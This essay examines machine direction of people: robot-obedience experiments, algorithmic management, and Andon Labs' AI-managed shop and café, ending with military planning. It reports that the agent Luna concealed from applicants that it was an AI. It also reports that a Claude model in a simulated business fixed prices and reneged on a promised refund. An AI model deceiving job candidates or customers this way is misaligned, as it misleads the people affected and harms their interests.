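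The results show that people may welcome machine direction when it saves them a tedious job and makes the team faster. They are weaker evidence about obedience, because each round lasted about fifteen minutes, participants had nothing to lose, and the robot never assigned them anything they might object to. Field studies of workers are a harder test, since workers may take instructions from software for years and depend on it for their income.

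Stanley Milgram's experiments are the usual benchmark for obedience to unwelcome orders. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) recounts that 26 of 40 people in the first experiment, published in 1963, followed the experimenter's instructions to the last of 30 supposed electric shocks. The experimenter had no means of enforcing his orders. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) describes early partial replications, from the 2000s, that used robots and virtual characters. These replaced the person receiving the shocks, not the experimenter, so the studies tested how readily people would hurt a machine rather than obey one.

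*Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) put a robot in the experimenter's role. Instead of giving electric shocks, participants renamed computer files by hand, a job that became more tedious as the batches grew. They could stop whenever they liked, but the experimenter urged them to continue. A human experimenter kept 86% of participants going until the 80-minute limit. A small humanoid robot was much less effective, but it still got 46% to reach the limit on a pointless task they wanted to abandon.

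In Poland, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) ran a version closer to Milgram's, with a robot as experimenter in one group and a person in the other. In both groups, 90% of participants pressed all ten buttons on the supposed shock generator. The groups were small and nearly everyone obeyed, so the experiment could hardly have detected a modest difference between robot and human authority. It does show that people can be led to keep giving supposed electric shocks on a machine's orders in a university laboratory that has evidently put the machine in charge.

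Robinette and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, staged an apparent fire. A robot first led participants to a meeting room, making obvious navigation errors on the way for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. The robot, which carried a sign identifying it as an emergency guide, directed people towards an unfamiliar exit instead of the door they had come in by. All 26 followed it, including those who had watched it get lost a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people did not leave the way they had entered.

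Some participants may have assumed that a university would not put them in danger, in which case they were trusting the researchers as much as the robot. But people in a real building could make a similar assumption about whoever installed its emergency equipment. In either case, they would be following the machine because they think a competent organisation is responsible for it.

*Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors* (Lanz, Briker and Gerpott, 2024) reports four experiments with 1,701 people in total. Participants consistently complied less with unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one, including in an experiment with real money at stake. One explanation the data supported is that people attributed less of a mind to the AI supervisor.

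The difference between expert and practical authority may explain part of this pattern. People in smoke follow a robot because they think it knows the way out, and they don't need to believe it has a right to command them. Expertise gives people no such reason to follow an instruction to do something wrong or pointless. Whoever gives that instruction has to rely on a claim to obedience, which a human supervisor seems able to make more effectively than a robot. The Polish experiment doesn't fit this explanation well, because people told to hurt someone obeyed a robot as readily as they obeyed a person.

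### What people say and what they do

Many studies of AI managers ask people what they think of the manager but don't test whether they would follow its instructions. Han, Cui and Yasseri (2026), in *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers*, ran two such experiments with 2,505 people in total. Participants solved a puzzle together online, and a supposed AI manager chose the best player to receive a bonus, though the choice was actually random.

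In the first experiment, which described the manager only in text, winning or losing this lottery had the largest effect on people's ratings. Winners thought the manager fairer, more competent and more trustworthy than losers did. Losers judged it less harshly if the text described it as a confident problem-solver. High approval of AI managers in a survey may therefore reflect how generous the managers have been so far.

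People may also approve of an AI adviser without acting any differently. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how to donate money after a discussion with a chatbot, a discussion with another person, or no advice. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The chatbots gave more facts and justified their recommendations more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups.

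Skitka's students did the reverse, underestimating their aid but obeying it anyway. They were busy with a joystick and had a ready-made instruction in front of them. Maier's participants, by contrast, had time to talk and were choosing according to their own values, on which no adviser could claim to be right 95% of the time. Asking people whether they trust a machine is therefore a poor way to find out whether it directs them. Watching what they do when it is wrong is more informative.

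### The moral crumple zone

When people follow a machine and disaster results, investigators and the press often blame the person closest to it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how an operator with limited control over an automated system can take the moral and legal blame for its failure, which protects the system and the people who built and managed it.

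One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the readings the operators relied on misled them into thinking there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident primarily to human error in a front-page headline. Elish argues that the attention paid to the operators' mistakes obscured the roles of the control room's designers and of the managers who had ignored recurring problems with the plant's filters.

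The second Patriot shootdown fits the idea closely. An Army board of inquiry recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted and a clear case of hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The director had the authority to stop the engagement, but he had little time and a false picture of what was happening.

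Elish also discusses Uber's fatal test-car crash in Tempe. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The concept fits her less well than it fits the tactical director, because an operator who had been watching the road might well have seen the pedestrian in time. But Uber was also at fault, given its own decisions about the car.

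A person who follows a machine's recommendation may have as little real choice as Owens's soldier, but she is in a worse position when someone complains. The soldier can refer complaints to the officer who gave the order, while the organisation that supplied her software can point out that the decision was formally hers.

The prospect of blame may not make people check a machine more carefully. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots in simulated flights. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but accountability imposed by the researchers had no significant effect on performance. Careful pilots may simply be the ones who feel accountable, in which case threatening the others with blame would not make them more careful.

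## Workplaces where software already directs people

A worker who ignores an instruction from software may lose pay or a job, unlike a laboratory volunteer, who can ignore a robot and go home. *Algorithmic management* is the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues introduced the term in 2015 in a study of Uber and Lyft drivers, and the practice has since spread to ordinary employers. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 firms, published in 2025, about 90% of American firms used at least one such tool, compared with 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. The survey counted modest tools along with powerful ones, so these figures do not measure how much the software decides.

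### From order to warning in a warehouse

In a typical large warehouse, a customer's order for a kettle goes to software that finds the right shelf, groups the order with others for items stored nearby and assigns a worker to collect them. Her handheld scanner displays an aisle, a shelf and a quantity. She scans the shelf, then the kettle, and the next item appears. She may never see a list of the day's work, in which case she can't rearrange it or leave the heavy boxes until after lunch.

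Every scan records a time, so the software can calculate how many items a worker collects per hour and how long she goes without scanning. Suppose the target is 100 items an hour. If she spends six minutes going to the toilet, she has to collect those 100 items in 54 minutes. Nobody has forbidden the break, but she has to work about 11% faster to make up for it. If her rate stays too low, the system generates a warning, and enough warnings can lead to dismissal.

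Human managers choose the target and the penalties in advance, and a supervisor on the floor delivers the warning. He may cancel it if, for example, he knows that a conveyor jammed that morning. In 2019 The Verge published a letter from a lawyer for Amazon about a warehouse in Baltimore, where the company had dismissed about 300 people for low productivity in little more than a year. According to the letter, the system generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. Amazon said supervisors could override it. Both statements can be true if the supervisor is on the loop, meaning that a dismissal goes ahead unless he cancels it.

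### From request to deactivation on a ride-hailing platform

When a passenger requests a car, the platform estimates how soon each free driver could arrive. It can pass over the nearest driver if that reduces the total wait across passengers. Suppose Ana is two minutes from one passenger and three from another, while Ben is four minutes from the first and ten from the second. If the platform sends Ana to the first passenger, Ben has to take the second, and the two passengers wait twelve minutes in total. If it sends Ana to the second and Ben to the first, they wait only seven. Ana doesn't see this calculation and knows only that the app has sent her past a closer fare.

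The offer reaches the driver's phone with a countdown, which lasted 15 seconds in the 2015 study. If she accepts, the app gives her a route and records the trip, and afterwards the passenger rates her. The platform also tracks how often she declines or cancels trips. Depending on the company, doing so too often may cost her bonuses or bring a warning, and a low rating or suspected fraud can lead to *deactivation*, where the platform blocks her account and she can no longer work through it.

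Staff at the company do not approve each trip. They usually become involved only afterwards, when a driver complains or the software flags an account, and even then their role may be small. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of several drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated under European data-protection law.

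Software can also end someone's job without evaluating the worker. The Conversation describes the case of Diallo, whose previous manager had failed to renew his contract in a new computer system. Other automated systems then acted on the missing entry, and he lost his job. His managers could not explain or overrule the dismissal. The software had control over Diallo's employment, even though no person or program had decided to dismiss him.

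### When disagreement needs a defence

Interviews with workers show how such systems operate where pay doesn't depend on a countdown. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers at their workplaces for about an hour and a half each and had them demonstrate the systems they used. Six were doctors, whose software gave advice but left the decision to them. Five worked in banking, where software approved or rejected loans and they had to explain the result to customers. The other five worked under systems that the researchers classed as managers: two crew members at a chain, a supply chain analyst, a recruiting director and a marketing manager.

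The managerial systems made compliance the default and deviation difficult. For the crew members and the analyst, assignments and supervision enforced the software's output. One crew member said a person now came in once a week to check that staff were following the system. For the recruiting director and the marketing manager, the software only made recommendations, but colleagues expected them to start from these. Once a recommendation appeared, the recruiting director said, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." He had to justify himself to his team whenever he rejected one.

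Compliance was far from complete. The other crew member said that staff followed the system for a while after each check and then went back to working as they liked. Lee and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Cheon and Erickson, in which warehouse workers played "work games" that undermined the metrics while appearing to comply. A dashboard can make software seem to direct people more than it does, because it records the scans but not what workers do to produce them.

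The analyst said that ignoring the system "breaks everything for everyone else." He has a point. In the example of Ana and Ben, if Ana insists on taking the closer passenger, the other one waits ten minutes. But Ana can't tell an instruction that helps the whole fleet from one that is simply bad. Workers in the study wanted to question patterns more than single instructions. One asked why the same colleague was always at the bar and whether speed was really the reason, which an explanation of a single shift would not have answered.

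He also missed talking to managers and other workers, since the system left so little to discuss. In a separate study, *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026) held six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers imagined AI "clones" of managers, trained on a manager's messages and past decisions. Participants could picture the clones attending meetings, passing on information and doing routine work, but worried about accountability, trust and losing informal contact. According to Lee and colleagues' summary, workers accepted such agents as a supplement to talking with a manager but not as a substitute. The clones were hypothetical, so these findings are about what participants expected.

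The interview study is also limited by its scale, since five people can show that a pattern exists but not how common it is. Each role came almost entirely from one industry, so the researchers could not separate the effects of the software's role from the industry's. Whether a recommendation system counts as a "manager" also depends on their definition, which requires only that people are expected to follow the system and must justify departing from it. That is a reasonable test of direction, but a strict style guide would also meet it.

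### Luna's shop

The systems described so far each manage part of a job. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses, has tried giving an agent nearly all of a manager's work. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*, the company signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and gave an agent called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000, a corporate card and internet access. It told Luna to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. The shop, Andon Market, opened on April 1, 2026.

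Luna wrote the job advertisement and had it online within minutes. Claw Times, retelling an NBC report, says there were more than 100 applications and roughly 20 interviews, which Luna conducted by video call with its camera off. The Next Web says the interviews were by phone and that Luna offered some applicants work after a single call of five to 15 minutes. Computer science students applied out of curiosity, but Luna turned them down because they had no retail experience.

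Luna sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked. When Andon Labs questioned this, Luna replied that mentioning it in the listing "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". This implies that some people would have wanted to know before applying. A human recruiter who hid an unpopular fact about a job would have the same motive, but Luna was hiding the fact that the boss would be an AI.

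Once the shop opened, Luna supervised it through security cameras, email and a phone line. After camera stills showed staff using their phones, it tightened the rules in the employee handbook, according to Claw Times. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written by Luna, describes dozens of decisions a day on suppliers, prices, orders and staff schedules, most of them made without human input. Luna refers problems it can't solve to "the Board". An agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, though reports of Luna's mistakes suggest that nobody was checking every order. Luna bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the remaining 999 on sale. The day after the opening, it lost the rota and emailed every employee asking whether someone could come in.

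The shop's most telling failure came in June, when two members of the digital psychiatry division at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, tried to buy something while Luna, the manager with the authority to sell, was offline. The employee in the shop was capable of handling the sale, but nobody had authorised him or her to take cash, a card or an online payment. The visitors spent about two weeks arranging the purchase by email, and the mugs arrived broken.

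### Who dismissed the worker

One of Luna's employees arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a rule in its handbook that three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal warning, and further lateness to dismissal, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report in The Decoder. But Luna lost track of the handbook and formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals. On one of the worker's solo shifts, the shop opened 68 minutes late. The worker had also bought snacks on the company card and left the shop floor without permission.

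The Next Web reports that Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training over several months but took no contractual action. The dismissal came only after Andon Labs stepped in. The title of Perrigo's *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (2026), the TIME exclusive on the case, is accurate only if recommending a dismissal counts as firing someone. The steps were as follows:

| Step | Who took it |
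|---|---|
| Writing the attendance rule | Luna |
| Prompting a review of the worker's record against the handbook | Andon Labs staff |
| Recommending a formal warning | Luna |
| Pointing out that the worker had already had warnings | Andon Labs staff |
| Recommending dismissal | Luna |
| Reviewing the recommendation, including its legal and ethical implications | Andon Labs staff |
| Carrying out the dismissal | Andon Labs staff |
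| Legal employer throughout | Andon Labs |

Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic* reports that Luna moved from a warning to dismissal only after further prompting. MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* describes the legal and ethical check. Andon Labs' write-up, quoted by Pirate Wires (2026), concedes that Luna "needed a nudge from us" to reach a decision. Luna also recommended breaking the news in a conversation, which meant that a human should do it. Profil, a Russian magazine, dates the dismissal to July, and it became public in mid-August.

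On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, Luna was at level 4 for the dismissal, because it suggested one option and people decided. When it ordered toilet seat covers, it was at level 7 or above. Even level 4 may overstate Luna's role in the dismissal, because staff who ask an agent to look again at a worker's lateness, and then give it a reason to be stricter, are likely to get a stricter answer. The staff could have reached the same decision without Luna.

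Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. So would much simpler software, since a program that only counted late arrivals would have issued a warning at the third one within 30 days. Luna could interview an applicant or draft a policy, which a warehouse system can't do, but it was worse at enforcing its own policy than that simple program would have been.

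The staff disagree about what working for Luna is like. One part-time employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, under a supervisor he called "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal hadn't unsettled him, and he was more concerned that Luna was failing to make money. Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers* quotes a description of the experience as "nauseating and disgusting". Internetua, a Ukrainian site summarising the TIME story, attributes a similar reaction to a worker who stays because he needs the job. He follows Luna's instructions without admiring its judgement or accepting that it should be giving them. His need for a wage would keep him working under a bad human manager too.

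### Mona's café and the question of models

In mid-April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by a second agent, Mona. Mona runs on Google's Gemini and controls almost everything except making and serving the coffee, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). To hire a barista, Mona posted the listings, screened applications, held phone interviews and made offers, Fortune (2026) reports. The café passed a Swedish labour inspection.

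The baristas' trouble was with Mona's everyday instructions. One told AFP, in Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, that Mona messages him at all hours of the night, doesn't remember his holiday requests and regularly asks him to pay for purchases out of his own pocket. Leave appears to have been easier to get under Luna, since The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?* mentions "plenty of candles and time off" at the San Francisco shop. A forgotten holiday request is harder on a worker than a refused one, because the worker can dispute a refusal but may not learn that a request was forgotten until the rota appears.

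Mona's other mistakes also made work for the staff. It ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When told of the problem, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account of the "Hall of Shame", a shelf where the baristas display Mona's stranger purchases to customers. *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (Nextgov, 2026) adds that Mona booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff. It also scheduled a delivery for five o'clock on a Sunday morning, when the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes, so someone would have to be there to receive it.

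The two businesses differ too much in trade, city, labour law and staff to allow a fair comparison of Claude and Gemini. Luna's exact model is also uncertain, since The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6 and TechFeed names Claude Opus 4.8, and the company may have changed it along the way. The two agents failed in similar ways, though. Luna lost its handbook and its rota, Mona lost holiday requests, and neither business was making a profit. Internetua reports that the San Francisco shop had lost nearly $40,000 by August.

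Project Vend, an earlier experiment by Andon Labs and Anthropic, allows a slightly better comparison because the business stayed roughly the same. In the first phase, a Claude agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom at a loss, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes for less than they had cost. In the second phase, Claudius ran on a newer model and had inventory tools and customer records. Revenue improved and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared, though Anthropic still found the agent naive about contracts and impostors. Because the model and tools changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

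Later models may also be harsher bosses. Petersson has warned that developers increasingly train models to pursue goals ruthlessly. Andon Labs saw some of this ruthlessness in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6, running a simulated vending business, fixed prices with competitors and promised a customer a refund, then decided not to pay it. The simulation had no employees, so it is only indirect evidence of how such a model would treat them. But Luna's leniency in the summer of 2026 is a poor guide to how AI managers will behave once they can remember their own rules.

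### People for hire by AI agents

A company pays Luna's staff their wages, while RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, offers a looser arrangement. People list their skills and location, and AI agents can search the profiles through a software interface, assign a task and pay in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to an ordinary currency. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports the founder's figure of 10,000 users within 48 hours.

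That figure counts people willing to work and does not measure how much work they got. If 10,000 people register and agents pay for 100 tasks, at least 99% of the users have never worked for a machine. The early tasks do not suggest much demand. One account offered $100 for holding up a sign saying that an AI had paid for it, and another offered $5 for photographs of things an AI would find "fascinating or confusing". A Wired reporter who offered himself for hire that month earned nothing and found that much of the available work was publicity for AI companies. The Decoder described the platform as probably just a gimmick.

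It is harder to establish how many of the clients are autonomous. A task posted through the software interface could have at least three origins. A person might have written it and used a program to post it. A person might have asked an agent to get a parcel collected, and the agent might have worked out that it needed to hire someone. Or an agent with a budget and a broad goal might have come up with the errand itself. In the first case the software only relays a human instruction, while in the other two it chooses what to tell the worker to do. The worker and anyone counting tasks on the website see the same message in all three cases, so telling them apart would require the agents' logs.

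Luna's dealings with contractors are better evidence that agents hire people, because Andon Labs has described the goal, the budget and the agent's choices. Luna commissioned a muralist for the shop. It also tried to hire a painter for the storefront but picked one in Afghanistan, apparently because it had trouble with an alphabetical menu of countries.

### The four tests in these workplaces

The four questions about goals, refusal, override and accountability give different answers for these workers:

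| Worker | Who sets the goal | What refusal costs | Who can override in time | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse picker | The company; the software sets each task | Warnings, then the job | A supervisor, if he notices | The company |
| Ride-hailing driver | The platform; the software offers each trip | A fare, perhaps bonuses or the account | The driver can decline; staff step in afterwards | The driver for the driving, the platform for the offer |
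| Andon Market employee | Andon Labs; Luna sets the daily work | Little so far, though the job is at risk in the end | Andon Labs staff | Andon Labs |
| Person hired on RentAHuman | The agent's owner or the agent | The fee | The worker, by declining | Unclear; probably whoever owns the agent |

People set the overall goal in nearly every row, so that test hardly distinguishes the workplaces. They differ more in what happens when a worker refuses an instruction. The warehouse system cannot converse and may run on simple rules, but it has the firmest control over its workers because the employer has tied penalties to its measurements. Luna can negotiate and write policies, yet an employee could be late for most of his shifts and keep his job for months. How far software directs people depends heavily on what the employer does to those who disobey it, and much less on how intelligent the software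 is.

Andon Labs also limited what its agents could do to their staff. Fortune reports that the San Francisco workers have guaranteed pay and full legal protections, and quotes the company as saying that "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". The company told AFP that it would have intervened in Stockholm if Mona had offered poor salaries. An ordinary employer may not have the staff or the desire to watch its software this closely.

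### What the law reserves for people

The European Union's Platform Work Directive requires digital labour platforms, which organise paid work through automated systems, to have a person make certain decisions. Its rules on those systems protect the self-employed as well as employees. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law.

Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. Platforms must also have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the systems, and platforms must protect them from dismissal for doing so. Platforms must evaluate how the systems' decisions affect workers at least every two years. Workers can ask for an explanation of a decision and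 request a review, and the platform must reply to the review request within two weeks.

None of this requires a human to assign trips. The platform has to tell drivers about the systems that allocate work and the main factors in their decisions, but the software can still send Ana past the closer passenger all day. The directive therefore lets software do most of the directing, but reserves for people the decision to deactivate a driver, which gives the software's directions their force. Whether this makes a difference depends on how people make that decision. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each proposed deactivation and approves them all may satisfy a careless reading of the rule, but the Amsterdam court has already held that symbolic human involvement does not count under the older data-protection law.

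The directive also does not cover all algorithmic management. It applies to digital labour platforms, and a warehouse that employs its own pickers, or a café like Mona's, is not normally one. Data-protection law still gives workers there some protection against significant decisions made solely by automated means. RentAHuman would be a borderline case in Europe, because the directive puts its duties on platforms, and a site that only helps clients find workers may not organise the work at all. The agent would organise it instead.

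American law varies by state, and some of it deals with the measurements themselves. Since 2022, California has required large warehouse employers to disclose their quotas in writing and barred them from punishing a worker for missing a quota that leaves no time for meal breaks, rest breaks or the toilet. The picker who had to make up six minutes could use that law even if a human supervisor had approved her warning.

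States have found it harder to agree on who should make the decision. Fortune (2025) cited Colorado as having already legislated on what AI may do to employees, but the state's lawmakers later postponed the start of the law. California's legislature passed a "No Robo Bosses" bill in 2025 that would have barred employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October as too broad. An Illinois law in force since January 2026 forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, discipline or dismissal and requires them to tell workers that they are using it, but does not require a person to make the decision.

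Courts are working out who is liable when an employer uses another firm's software. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in the University of Miami's business law review, discusses the case of Derek Mobley, who applied for more than 100 jobs through systems run by Workday, a supplier of personnel software, and was rejected every time. He alleged that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday replied that the employers did the hiring. In 2024 a federal judge let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting applicants to its software.

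## The argument that armed forces will put people under machine direction

Armed forces have a stronger reason than employers to hand decisions to machines, because an army that keeps slower human planners may lose a war rather than just some business. Adams (2001), in *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking*, argued that weapons would become too fast and too numerous for people to direct, leaving armies little choice but to let computers make many of the decisions.

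Breaking Defense (2019) named two kinds of combat in which people already could not keep up: defending networks against botnets (large groups of hijacked computers) and shooting down salvos of missiles. A war with Russia or China might spread the problem across a whole theatre, with thousands of targets to find, identify and attack at once.

Adams's argument leaves open what people would do once machines made the decisions. They might supervise the machines, leave the battlefield, or stay and carry out what the machines decide.

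### Scharre's case for centaurs

Paul Scharre expects people to stay in charge. He accepts that fully autonomous weapons have some uses but argues that mixed teams will usually outperform people or machines alone. Machines combine large amounts of data, react quickly and strike precisely, while people cope better with unexpected situations and can make the moral judgements needed in war. In a passage quoted in *Conscientious Centaurs*, Scharre writes that such teams can have the precision and reliability of automation without losing the flexibility of human intelligence.

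Scharre's example is the American counter-rocket, artillery and mortar gun, whose crew must authorise each engagement. He recommends this arrangement wherever possible, but expects that as combat speeds up, more systems will have only a supervisor who can step in. Others have since extended his idea from weapons to headquarters. The Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs*, for example, applies it to staffs that plan whole campaigns.

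Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the gun is really a minotaur, because its operators are unlikely to contradict the computer. The rate at which crews refuse engagements would not settle this, since a low rate might only mean that the computer rarely picks a friendly aircraft. One would have to know what crews do when it picks one. But even a crew that approves every engagement does very little at the machine's direction, because its only task is to press a button. The idea of a minotaur fits better where people do most of the physical work.

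### The case for minotaurs

Sparrow and Henschke's argument rests on four premises:

1. Machines are better at the thinking that war requires than at its physical work.
2. This gap will last for the foreseeable future.
3. Forces that let machines make decisions will act faster and win.
4. Soldiers will come to treat reliable machine advice as orders.

The first two premises explain why armies would still need people on the battlefield, though more for physical work than for planning. The third gives armies a motive to let machines decide, and the fourth explains how machines could end up directing soldiers even if nobody chose to put them in charge. Sparrow and Henschke conclude that in key kinds of warfare, teams led by machines will beat teams led by people, and will also beat people or autonomous weapons operating alone.

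The first premise reverses what AI researchers expected in the 1950s. Seeing, walking and handling objects turned out to be harder for machines than chess and mathematics, which those researchers had thought were the difficult part of intelligence. Sparrow and Henschke argue that the same is true in war, where software can combine sensor feeds faster than any staff, but emplacing a gun, building defences or clearing a house still takes people. They think military planners have overlooked this because their most successful robots are drones, which have few obstacles to avoid in open sky and no objects to handle.

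One objection is that machines can't judge who is a lawful target. Sparrow and Henschke reply that the setting often makes the judgement easy. In a particular battle, every enemy tank or submarine may be a legitimate target, and software can tell a tank from a civilian vehicle. This reply works for a tank battle in a desert, but not for a city where fighters wear ordinary clothes.

### How well machines plan

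Two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 are evidence against the first premise. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes how officers used Donovan, a Scale AI assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In one wargame set in the Pacific, a team on a staff course asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan looked sound, and the players did not notice until thirty minutes into the game that it failed to account for limits on resources. Even then, one of them said, "The machine said it was okay." The team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

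In the other exercise, students training as Army strategists drafted a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation. The lead facilitator noted that the students had left out Taiwan, which Donovan had not mentioned either. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models can't reason *abductively*, which they define as drawing inferences about a problem without precedent. They argue that a model trained on existing text can only extend old patterns.

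The Taiwan example does not support such a broad conclusion. The students also missed Taiwan, and the facilitator noticed only after having seen earlier classes make the same omission, which is also learning from patterns. In the U.S. Army War College podcast, Scharre pointed out that chess and Go programs have found opening moves whose value people understood only later in the game. These programs show that a machine can learn from examples and still come up with something new, although they learned in games with fixed rules and so do not show that a language model could foresee a new kind of war.

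Donovan's failure to account for resources is a better objection to the first premise. But the evidence is old, because GPT-4o dates from May 2024 and is far behind the agents of late 2026, and Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal.

The US Air Force has run larger trials, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In the second, in 2025, tools from two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The solutions were about as accurate as those people produced. That is some 300 solutions per problem from each tool, and a commander who spent a minute on each would need five hours for a single problem. In practice, software would have to select the few she sees, and that selection could matter more than her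 choice among them.

The third sprint, in September 2025, tested outline plans, which the armed forces call courses of action. American, Canadian and British personnel and software tools worked on problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. AI tools could produce a plan in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

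Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment, gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put the human planners under stress and given them unfamiliar problems. One participant was an airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing material, and the planners forgot much of it under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance so its software could use them. None of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

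The two percentages also aren't directly comparable, because one is for the best tool and the other is for human planners in general. The best human team may have done much better than 48%.

Producing courses of action is only one of the 13 steps that the Air Force lists for turning a problem into an executable plan. If software did all 13 steps, got each one right 97% of the time, and nobody corrected its mistakes, only about 67% of its plans would be free of errors. The same calculation at 48% would give human staffs fewer than one sound plan in 10,000. They do better than that because people catch one another's mistakes along the way. The trial did not test whether software could also catch mistakes along the way.

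In May 2026 the Air Force held another experiment, which combined tools from different companies. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early data again showed much faster decisions, though the analysis was not finished. So the evidence that machines plan faster is consistent, but most of the evidence that they plan better comes from one experiment with carefully prepared data.

Sparrow and Henschke accept that a machine could not yet do a general's job. AI programs excel at wargames because they can play the same game over and over, but military simulations do not represent real units, terrain and populations accurately enough. This may change. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that a senior Air Force official expects AI to transform wargames in the coming years. Better simulations would help human commanders too, but software could practise in them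 millions of times.

### Whether robots will catch up

The war in Ukraine has somewhat weakened the second premise. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported that it had attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only ground robots and drones. In July 2025 another brigade said it had taken a position and captured Russian soldiers without sending in infantry. These operations showed that machines can replace people in some assaults. But people steered most of the machines remotely, so the teams were closer to Scharre's centaurs than to minotaurs.

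The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute in Washington, argues that mass-producing autonomous drones would require substitutes for Chinese components, and that these substitutes do not yet exist. To replace soldiers on a large scale, armed forces would also have to redesign their doctrine, units, training and supply lines, and it might be too late to do so once a major war had begun.

Better robots would not necessarily put people back in charge. Soldiers would no longer have to carry shells at a computer's direction, but the robots would give no one a reason to take the planning away from the computer. Suppose an artillery battery has 40 soldiers who go where software sends them. If robots take over the driving and loading, perhaps six mechanics remain, and software may still decide which vehicle they repair first. The software would direct fewer people, but those people would have no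 more say over the guns than before.

Sparrow and Henschke also warn that robots may not restore human leadership. The software advances that let a robot deal with the uncertainty of crossing a ruined street may also make AI better at strategy. If the second premise fails, the most likely result is therefore an army with fewer people.

### When faster decisions win

American officials largely accept the third premise. Henley writes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the armed forces must make decisions faster than any adversary. War Room (2026), the War College's online journal, published the stronger claim that putting people inside systems that work at machine speed may make those systems worse, even if people have better judgement.

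The value of faster planning depends on how long everything else takes. Suppose an infantry company needs 10 minutes to gather reports, 19 to plan, 5 to approve the plan and 60 to walk to its objective. If software cuts the planning to one minute, the total falls from 94 minutes to 76, about a fifth. This helps, but a better plan could easily help more than a faster one. Speed matters more in defending against a missile that arrives in one minute, because planning that takes 19 minutes would finish too late to be of use.

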